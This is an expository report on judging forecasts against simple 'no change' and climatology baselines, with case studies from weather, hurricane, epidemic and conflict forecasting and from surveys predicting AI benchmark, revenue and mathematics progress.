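Schloer and colleagues also tested AIFS-SUBS on 2007–2011, which they had excluded from its training data. Its forecasts of the tropical cloud signal of the Madden–Julian Oscillation were useful for 33 days, compared with 25 for the physics-based model. They warn that five years contain few independent episodes. The training data also included years before and after the test period, so the model could have learned about the climate from later years, which is impossible in the live competition.

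#### The rest of the first year

ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists CMAandFDU (a team from the China Meteorological Administration and Fudan University), SBUHybrid and IgnisNeuralis42 as top scorers for March to May 2026. MicroDuet's team isn't on the list, although ECMWF invited it to present at the annual review in September. Such lists can include teams chosen for reasons other than rank, so this is only weak evidence that the lead changed.

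By the end of the first year, more than 45 teams had competed. ECMWF concluded that correcting physics-based forecasts and combining different models both help. It has since added the Madden–Julian Oscillation and the number of days with tropical storms to the competition. From winter 2026–27, it also plans to show the average of the data-driven models as a benchmark, which would make it easier to see whether an individual entry improves on its competitors' combined forecast.

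### How the National Hurricane Center measures skill

Hurricane forecasts cover the shorter range, where a baseline should be easier to beat. The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts an active storm's position and strongest sustained wind every six hours, up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with the "best track", a smoothed reconstruction of each storm's path and strength.

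The baseline for a storm's position is CLIPER5, a statistical model that combines climatology and persistence. It uses the storm's own characteristics, such as its current motion, and the behaviour of past storms, but no data on the surrounding atmosphere. The Atlantic version is based on storms from 1931 to 2004. The baseline for wind is Decay-SHIFOR5, a similar model that also lowers the forecast wind when the track predicted by CLIPER5 crosses land. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives skill relative to these baselines as percentages.

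The baseline also helps to show how difficult a season was. In 2025, NHC's five-day wind errors in the Atlantic were 50% larger than the average for the previous five years, but the baseline's errors were 90% larger because unusually many storms strengthened rapidly. NHC's skill relative to the baseline therefore rose from 32% to 46%.

Some critics want a harder baseline, such as the average of several good models, because they doubt that CLIPER5 reflects how difficult a storm is to forecast. NHC checked this with data from 1990 to 2009 and found that CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official position errors one day ahead, but only 23% five days ahead. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude that CLIPER5 is suitable for a whole season but less useful for a single storm.

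The scoring doesn't penalize forecasters for expecting a storm to last longer than it does. A forecast counts only if the storm is still a tropical or subtropical cyclone at the time the forecast refers to. If forecasters expect a storm to last five days and it lasts only three, their forecasts for the final two days aren't scored.

### Google DeepMind in the 2025 season

NHC first used AI models in its live forecasting in 2025. The most successful was Google DeepMind's, which produces many possible tracks and averages them. The next table gives each method's average position error on the same cases, in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km). The two physics-based models are ECMWF's and the US Global Forecast System (GFS).

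| Position error, 2025 | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | | | | |
| CLIPER5 baseline | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |
| NHC official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| ECMWF physics | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| GFS physics | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
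| **Eastern Pacific** | | | | | |
| CLIPER5 baseline | 71.6 | 149.0 | 230.9 | 323.2 | 403.7 |
| NHC official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| ECMWF physics | 35.1 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 99.8 | 136.1 |
| GFS physics | 30.0 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 119.0 | 159.1 |

All of these forecasts beat the baseline, most of them easily. DeepMind's skill three days ahead in the Atlantic was 77%, and NHC's was 72%. NHC is harder to beat than the baseline because its forecasters see the models' forecasts, including DeepMind's, before issuing their own. DeepMind's errors were still 15–18% lower than NHC's from one to three days ahead in the Atlantic, and 22–27% lower at four and five days in the eastern Pacific.

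The advantage was therefore at short range in one ocean and at long range in the other, which suggests that individual storms strongly influenced the results. The Atlantic comparison contains only 59 five-day forecasts, equivalent to about 15 days of storm activity because NHC issues forecasts every six hours. The comparison also leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific, which occurred before DeepMind's forecasts were available.

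Wind speed was more difficult. The errors below are in knots (one is 1.85 km/h).

| Wind error, 2025 | 24 hours | 48 hours | 72 hours | 96 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atlantic** | | | | | |
| Decay-SHIFOR5 baseline | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| NHC official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| ECMWF physics | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
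| **Eastern Pacific** | | | | | |
| Decay-SHIFOR5 baseline | 11.7 | 16.8 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| NHC official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| DeepMind | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| ECMWF physics | 12.6 | 18.6 | 20.3 | 24.9 | 26.0 |

DeepMind's forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's in the Atlantic and less accurate in the eastern Pacific, where a specialised US hurricane model had the lowest five-day error, 12.0 knots. ECMWF's physics-based model had larger errors than the simple baseline at every lead time in the eastern Pacific and for the first 60 hours in the Atlantic. One of the world's best weather models can therefore have no skill at forecasting a particular quantity, even a few days ahead.

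Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in 2025 ECMWF's AI model also forecast wind speed no better than the baseline, although it had lower position errors than NHC's official forecast. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the wind error to a third in a retrospective test on the 2025 storms. The correction applies only to the model's single forecast, not to its set of many simulations.

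### The 2026 season

The 2026 results so far combine storms in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific up to 6 September. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's position errors were as much as 30% lower than NHC's at five days. DeepMind's wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as NHC's, and HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their biases, had the most accurate wind speed forecasts.

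These figures may be a poor guide to the Atlantic, where the season's first hurricane, Isaias, did not form until October. It made landfall near Destin, Florida. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The live forecast was impressive, but people noticed it because it succeeded, and one storm adds little to a season's average.

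Emergency managers also need forecasts that are steady, not just accurate on average. In September 2026, DeepMind had the most accurate overall track forecast for Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii. But its forecasts jumped around from one run to the next, whereas NHC's moved steadily eastward. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who analysed the forecasts, thought that NHC had settled on the right track sooner. NHC deliberately gives up some accuracy for steadiness, because officials who order an evacuation can't easily reverse it six hours later. The usual skill score doesn't measure steadiness.

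### Record-breaking weather

Good average scores don't show how a model will handle weather more extreme than anything in its training data. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025), Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues tested the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on past weather. They compared them with ECMWF's main physics-based model, which is one of the best existing systems rather than a simple baseline. The AI models had larger errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times. Their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records, and the errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken.

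One explanation is that the models can't extrapolate beyond their training data. Another is that they are trained to minimise average error, which favours forecasts closer to normal when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a physics-based forecast varies as much as the real weather and has a correlation of 0.9 with it. Shrinking every forecast 10% towards normal reduces the mean squared error slightly, from 0.20 to 0.19 times the variance of the weather. But it makes forecasts of record temperatures worse. When the temperature turns out to be four standard deviations above normal, the original forecast is on average 3.6 standard deviations above normal and the shrunken one 3.24.

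This is a case of the forecaster's dilemma, since picking out record events after they happen favours models that predict extremes more often. This bias may account for part of the physics-based model's advantage, but the finding still matters. Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models forecast too few records, so someone who relied on them for heat warnings would miss some of the worst days.

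Newer training methods may reduce the problem. AIFS-SUBS learns to produce a range of outcomes whose spread matches the real uncertainty, so it can give record-breaking weather some probability without making it the central forecast. The correction method behind MicroDuet can also target extremes. Guan and colleagues raised the skill of ECMWF's corrected forecasts for unusually hot weeks, three weeks ahead, by 51% from a base of 0.07 in tests on the weather of 2016–2024. But their threshold was the hottest 5% of past weeks, which is far less extreme than a record.

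They also tested the method on floods and found that it raised the raw forecast's skill by 76–92%. This is weaker evidence because they chose the cases from a catalogue of floods that had occurred, so the forecaster's dilemma applies too. NHC's check on rapidly strengthening storms in 2023–25 is fairer in this respect because it includes cases where rapid strengthening was forecast but did not happen. In the Atlantic, the official forecasts had lower errors than the models at almost every lead time, although most of that period came before DeepMind's model was available.

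## Testing epidemic and conflict forecasts

Unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of an epidemic can change the outcome. If people stay at home because forecasters expect a surge, the surge may be smaller and the forecast will look too high. The score can't show whether the forecaster misjudged the disease or prompted the response. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from dozens of teams, asked for forecasts that allowed for every way policy and behaviour might change. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in practice, most models assumed a particular course of events.

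Epidemic and conflict records are also less reliable than weather records. Some US states reported a backlog of COVID-19 deaths in a single week, which looked like a sudden surge. Testers can check whether such problems affect their conclusions by scoring the forecasts against more than one record. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* scored forecasts against European and American databases and found much the same results with both. Testing is also difficult because health officials and aid agencies most need warning of turning points, which are rare.

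### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate the current share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, a week or two before official figures arrived from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Google's engineers selected 45 search terms from 50 million candidates to match 1,152 official data points. With so many candidates, some will match by chance. For example, the engineers had to remove searches about high school basketball because the basketball season coincides with the flu season.

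Google Flu Trends' estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures for 2007–08, which the engineers had held back from the model. But it missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009, which began outside the usual season, and Google expanded the model to about 160 search terms. In February 2013 the model's estimate was more than double the official figure (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, *The Parable of Google Flu*, 2014). Its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011 to the start of September 2013. Google closed the service in 2015.

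In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) compared Google Flu Trends' estimates of the share of doctor visits that were flu-related, from March 2007 to August 2015, with a simple rule that this week's share equals last week's official figure. The rule had an average error of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends. They chose the rule after the event, but it has no parameters to tune. The choice of simple rule matters, since repeating the figure from a year earlier gave an error of 0.73.

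CDC revises its figures, so someone using the rule at the time would have had less accurate data. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the comparison with the figures CDC first published, the rule's error was 0.27 and Flu Trends' was 0.42. The rule's error was therefore 36% lower, down from a 47% advantage with the revised figures. Someone using the rule would also have had to wait until Friday for the previous week's figure, while Google updated its estimate daily. The delay probably made little difference, because Lazer and colleagues found that even three-week-old CDC figures gave better estimates than Flu Trends.

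The searches still contained information that could improve the baseline forecast. In the same paper, a baseline model using only past official figures had an average error of 0.31 points. Flu Trends alone did worse, at 0.49, but a model that combined the two had an error of 0.23.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The hub's baseline for deaths is the probabilistic "no change" forecast described earlier. If a state reported 100 deaths last week, and its past weekly changes were 5, 10, 20 and 40 in either direction, the baseline treats 60, 80, 90, 95, 105, 110, 120 and 140 deaths as equally likely next week. The forecast is centered on last week's count because it treats increases and decreases as equally likely, and its intervals are wider where weekly deaths have varied more.

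Teams submitted a median *m* and several intervals, which the hub scored with the weighted interval score:

WIS = [½|*y* − *m*| + Σ (*αₖ*/2)*Wₖ*] / (*K* + ½).

Here *y* is the outcome, *K* is the number of intervals, *αₖ* is the intended miss rate of interval *k*, and *Wₖ* is its Winkler score, which is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. The result approximates the CRPS, and lower is better.

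Cramer and colleagues evaluated forecasts of weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, made between April 2020 and October 2021. Of the 26 individual models that submitted often enough, 17 had lower errors than the baseline, three of them by 2% or less. The table shows some of the results, adjusted for differences in the weeks and places that teams forecast.

| Model | Error relative to baseline | Outcomes inside 95% interval |
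|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |

The baseline's 95% intervals were more reliable than those of nearly all the individual models, so the models' advantage came in large part from better central estimates and narrower intervals. Extra data didn't guarantee accuracy, since three of the seven best individual models used only counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

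The ensemble, which combined the eligible forecasts each week, was only slightly better than the best individual model, but nobody knew in advance which model that would be. The ensemble was rarely the most accurate for a particular state and week, but it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. It was also the only model to beat the baseline in all 55 locations. An agency must choose a forecast before the results are in, so this consistency is more useful to it than occasionally ranking first.

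Eleven models, including the ensemble, beat the "no change" baseline for deaths one week ahead, and 19 beat it four weeks ahead. The models' errors grew at longer range, but the baseline's errors grew faster because deaths had more time to move away from their latest value. In weather forecasting, by contrast, skill against climatology declines at longer range.

The models did worst when trends were changing. They generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. During some waves, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Forecasts of reported cases were much poorer during rapid change. Cramer and colleagues suggest that deaths are easier to forecast because they lag behind infections. Cases already reported can help predict deaths, but forecasting cases requires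 anticipating infections that haven't happened yet.

### FluSight

CDC runs a similar live competition for influenza, called FluSight, with about 30 teams. The teams now forecast weekly hospital admissions, and the baseline is again "no change". The 2024–25 season was a hard test for models trained on recent years. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* describes two separate peaks, with more than 50,000 admissions in the worst week, compared with fewer than 30,000 in the worst week of each of the previous two seasons. The higher peak came in February, whereas the previous two seasons had peaked in December.

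The same paper presents JHUAPL-DMD, which cuts the record into overlapping windows and fits a linear rule that predicts each window from the one before. In the first five weeks of the season, it outperformed both the baseline and CMU-TimeSeries, historically one of the best FluSight models. Five weeks of results are weak evidence, particularly at the start of a season, when admissions usually rise and a "no change" forecast performs worst.

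Influpaint, a diffusion model, has a longer record. It treats a season's admissions, across weeks and states, as an image and fills in the missing part. According to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, it came ninth of 17 in its first live season, 2022–23. The weeks it generated didn't connect properly with the observed weeks, and its 50% intervals contained only 36% of outcomes. After its developers changed the algorithm and the training data, it was among the top models in 2024–25. The live scores are good evidence of progress, but they come from different versions of the model, so the early scores are weak evidence of how well the current version forecasts.

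Such changes in rank make it risky to weight models by past performance. For example, weights based on 2022–23 would have given Influpaint little influence just as it was improving. The ensemble that CDC used in these seasons did not weight models by past performance. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ensembles that do.

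### Deaths in armed conflict

The Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS) is a research project that forecasts deaths in armed conflict. Entrants in its first competition forecast how deaths in Africa would change from October 2020 to March 2021. War broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020 and killed over 1,300 people in one month. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that a forecast of no change beat most of the models on common measures.

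The second competition asked for probability distributions instead of single numbers. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models by 23 June 2024, using data up to April, to forecast each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Teams could forecast deaths by country worldwide, or by squares about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle East. The main score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), measured in deaths. Teams also produced forecasts for 2018–2023, because one year of wars provides little evidence. The preprint of *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) compares its description of the models to a pre-analysis plan. The organisers planned to score the live forecasts against provisional death counts, since final figures would take longer.

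The next table gives the scores of four simple rules at country level. Each year's forecasts used data up to the previous October.

| Rule | Average CRPS, 2018–2022 | CRPS, 2023 | Average, all six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.8 |
| Last observed month continues | 54.0 | 679.0 | 158.2 |
| Distribution of the country's past 12 months | 49.2 | 50.4 | 49.4 |
| Distribution of all countries over 20 years | 56.9 | 52.7 | 56.2 |

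"No change" did slightly better than "no deaths" until 2023, when its error was over twelve times as large. This is probably because October 2022 was exceptionally deadly in Ethiopia, and the rule extended that month's death rate through 2023, when the fighting had largely stopped. One war can therefore change which baseline looks best. Using the past 12 months is safer because it includes quieter months. The organisers added this rule after the competition had begun, so they excluded it from the formal standard, although one team had entered a version of it from the start.

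The organisers left the full comparison of the entries to a second article. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) set up a public leaderboard that ranked the live forecasts each month. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) report detailed results for their own entries on 2018–2023. Their models first estimate the chance of any deaths in each map square, then the distribution of deaths if any occur. The models beat rules based on conflict history on three scores, with very few exceptions, but the margins were tiny. This test is pseudo-prospective, and such evidence deserves caution because leakage has produced false advantages in this field before.

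The models did worse than the simple rules in countries without violence and clearly better in countries and years with violence. Mittermaier and colleagues argue that the violent cases matter most. But selecting cases by whether violence occurred creates the forecaster's dilemma, because a model that forecast deaths everywhere would also look better on those cases. The models also scored better than the simple rules across all cases, which is more convincing evidence.

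### Why "no change" is so hard to beat

Suppose conflict breaks out in 2% of the months in which a country is at peace, and kills 100 people each time. If a forecaster must give a single number and is scored on absolute error, the best forecast is zero deaths unless the chance of an outbreak exceeds 50%. Even a forecaster who knows the risk exactly can't beat a forecast of "no change" on this score.

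A full distribution lets the forecaster state the risk, but doing so improves the score only slightly. Always forecasting no deaths gives an average CRPS of 2. Stating the 2% chance every month gives 100 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 1.96. Suppose another forecaster has a watch-list that covers a tenth of the country-months (one country in one month) and half of all outbreaks. The chance of an outbreak is then 10% on the list and 1.1% elsewhere. Stating these chances gives an average of 1.89, less than 6% better than always forecasting no deaths, although the list would be very valuable to an aid agency.

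This explains how a skilled forecast can beat a baseline by only a tiny margin. Mittermaier and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by simulating forecasts of different quality on data in which less than 0.4% of observations were above zero. A tiny margin can also come from luck, which the tester still has to rule out.

A forecast of "no change" does best on average because most weeks and months resemble the ones before. But it can never predict the onset of an epidemic or conflict. During an epidemic, it underestimates cases every week until the peak and overestimates them afterward.

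### Scoring onsets without rewarding constant alarm

Cramer and colleagues warn that scoring only the weeks in which a trend changed leads to the same dilemma. A tester can avoid it by choosing cases based on what was known when the forecast was made. A test of conflict forecasts could include every country with no conflict deaths in the previous 12 months, whether or not violence followed. The next table applies this method to the invented example and adds a forecaster who gives a 90% chance of an outbreak every month.

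| Forecaster | Brier score, outbreaks only | Brier score, all peaceful country-months | Log score, all peaceful country-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.01 | 0.794 | 2.259 |
| Always 0% ("no change") | 1.00 | 0.0200 | Infinite |
| Always 2% (base rate) | 0.96 | 0.0196 | 0.098 |
| Watch-list | 0.89 | 0.0189 | 0.087 |

A forecast that always raises the alarm ranks first when only country-months with outbreaks are scored, but it has by far the worst Brier score when all country-months are scored. The right baseline is the 2% base rate, because a "no change" forecast gives outbreaks zero probability. The watch-list scores about 0.53 nats per outbreak better than the base rate. If country-months were independent, the tester would need roughly 2,100 of them, containing about 42 outbreaks, for an 80% chance of a significant result.

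A score should also distinguish a warning that comes slightly early from one that is completely wrong. Hegre and colleagues, for example, say that predicting violence three months too early is better than predicting it twelve months too early. To do this, the tester can ask for the probability that conflict will have begun by the end of each of the next 12 months, then add up the 12 Brier scores. If conflict begins in month 6, a forecaster who was certain it would begin in month 4 is wrong about two of the 12 questions and scores 2, while one who was certain of peace scores 7. If there is no conflict, a forecaster who was certain it would begin in month 1 scores 12. The total is a proper score because each of the 12 scores is proper.

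To test forecasts of epidemic turning points, the tester can ask the same question every week, because nobody knows during a wave which week will be the peak. The question might be whether hospital admissions in four weeks will be at least 25% higher than now, with a matching question about a fall. The baseline is how often such changes followed the same point in earlier seasons. Every quiet week counts against a forecaster who always expects a surge. The protocol should also say how to handle reporting backlogs, for instance by requiring the rise to last two weeks, so that a late batch of reports doesn't count as a new wave.

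## Testing people's forecasts of AI progress

Many measures of AI progress can move in only one direction. For example, the best score on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models, can't fall. A forecaster can therefore often beat a baseline of "no change" just by expecting some improvement. Continuing the recent trend is usually a harder baseline to beat. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which political experts forecast less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation.

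In an early test of AI forecasts, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected predictions of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for a strong record in forecasting tournaments) both underestimated progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. By the second year the AI experts were better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

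### A tournament that lost to two simple rules

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, says they began in June 2022 and made their last revisions on 31 October. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion barely moved either group towards the other's views.

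By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both groups did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that continued the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it did not beat the trend algorithm.

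The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of "no change" does well on such questions almost automatically, as it does for conflict deaths in peaceful countries.

The Institute's summary omits the algorithms' settings, such as how many past years determined the trend or how much uncertainty surrounded it. It also combines all subjects into one comparison, although the participants' errors differed greatly between subjects. The next table shows the probabilities participants gave to four AI outcomes that occurred.

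| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A "no change" forecast would have done even worse than both groups on the Olympiad question. It assigns the medal a probability of zero, for a Brier score of 1, while the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84.

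The participants expected too much change in climate technology. Superforecasters forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts forecast $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but machines removed 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both subjects, which made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology.

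The simple algorithms' overall success is therefore poor evidence that predicting "no change" beats people at forecasting AI. The trend algorithm may have beaten people on the AI questions too, but the combined result can't show whether it did. The results also don't favour either side in the debate about existential risk, because participants' accuracy didn't correlate significantly with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

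### The AI Digest survey against "no change"

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the 421 responses, which came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They were therefore unusually optimistic about the pace of AI and don't represent experts in general.

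Nobody registered a baseline, but the survey gave starting values, so a "no change" baseline is easy to add afterwards. The table shows how far each forecast was from the outcome. Figures in brackets use an alternative starting value.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of median | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.53 (0.52) |
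| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55.0% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 25.9 (9.2) |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2.0% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 38.7 (16.7) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn ($6.4bn) | $16bn | $30.4bn | $14.4bn | $25.7bn ($24.0bn) |
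| Americans naming computers or technological advances as the top national problem | 0.38% (0.45%) | 2% | 0.625% | 1.375 | 0.245 (0.175) |

The median forecast is more accurate than a forecast of "no change" on all five benchmarks and on revenue. On public concern, its error is at least five times as large as that of "no change". Some respondents who gave high figures had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention.

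The benchmark wins are less impressive than they look. When a score rises, any forecast of a rise less than twice the actual one beats "no change". On SWE-bench, using the later starting value, any forecast between 71.7% and 90.1% would have won. Repeating the previous year's gain would have been a more demanding baseline. Epoch AI thinks the Cybench forecasts were low partly because some respondents judged the tasks to be hard and didn't extrapolate the existing trend.

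#### Starting values that moved

OpenAI announced its o3 model shortly after the survey opened, and the best reported scores on SWE-bench and FrontierMath jumped. The organisers updated the starting values several weeks into the survey, so the medians combine answers from people who had seen different figures. On FrontierMath, the median of forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. The combined median was therefore nearly perfect partly because these errors cancelled out.

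The measurements also changed. OpenAI had supplied the FrontierMath starting value of about 24%, but the outcome came from Epoch AI's own tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. The RE-Bench outcome covered only five of the seven tasks, and OSWorld's operators changed most of the benchmark's tasks in July.

The revenue question's starting figure of $4.7 billion was outdated because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the companies' annualised revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4. The same growth from the corrected figure would have given $21.8 billion and cut the error from $14.4 billion to $8.6 billion. That forecast would still have been too low, because revenue grew by a factor of about 4.75.

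#### Risk levels and intervals

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three ratings rose. A fourth question, about persuasion, had a median of 40%, but OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 and the organisers voided the question.

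The three remaining forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258. Always forecasting "no change" scores 1, but always saying 50% scores 0.25, slightly better than the respondents. With so few questions, how the organisers treat a single void can decide the result. If they had counted the voided question as "no", the respondents would have averaged 0.233 and beaten the 50% rule.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals. Across the questions on benchmarks, revenue and public concern, 77% of the intervals contained the outcome, so they were far better calibrated than the answers from Carlini's readers described earlier. The share ranged from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench. But the 906 intervals are about only seven outcomes, so they provide much less evidence about calibration than 906 intervals about different outcomes would.

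### Forecasts overtaken before the deadline

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In November and December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best score an AI system would achieve by the end of 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast was 14%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test set contained only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. Earlier models had together solved three of the problems, though none had solved more than one. The forecast was too low, but the size of the error is uncertain because the test set was so small.

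A later survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, collected forecasts of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), on 8 May METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so anyone who answered in the last few days could have known this.

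These medians are already certain to beat "no change", because any final record of at least 3.1 hours is closer to them than to 1.5 hours. They may still be far too low. Forecasters who expect a rise beat "no change" even if the actual rise is larger and they have underestimated progress, so the direction of an error is weak evidence about skill.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compared many such forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In August 2025 Todd had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September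 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd's comparison covers forecasts by many groups, including Todd's own failures. But it came out in October, when many of the deadlines were still more than two months away. When a record can only rise, we know a forecast was too low as soon as the record passes it, but we can't know it was too high until the deadline. For example, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high, but the outcome wasn't known in October. An early tally therefore tends to contain too many underestimates. This can't explain an error as large as the one on FrontierMath, but it weakens any claim about what share of forecasts were too low.

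The "no change" baseline did better on the wider economy. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point, and there were none.

#### The mathematics forecast

The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of those prize problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had put the chance of such a success by the end of 2027 at 7%.

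The researchers could give a median of 2054 and still think 2026 was possible. If someone gives a 50% chance by 2054 and spreads the risk evenly over the 30 years, the chance by September 2026 is 1 − 0.5^(1.75/30), or about 4%. On its own, this miss would be bad luck, but it is more worrying because it fits a pattern of underestimates about AI and mathematics, including those in the 2022 tournament.

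### Forecasters who grade themselves

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted. Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%.

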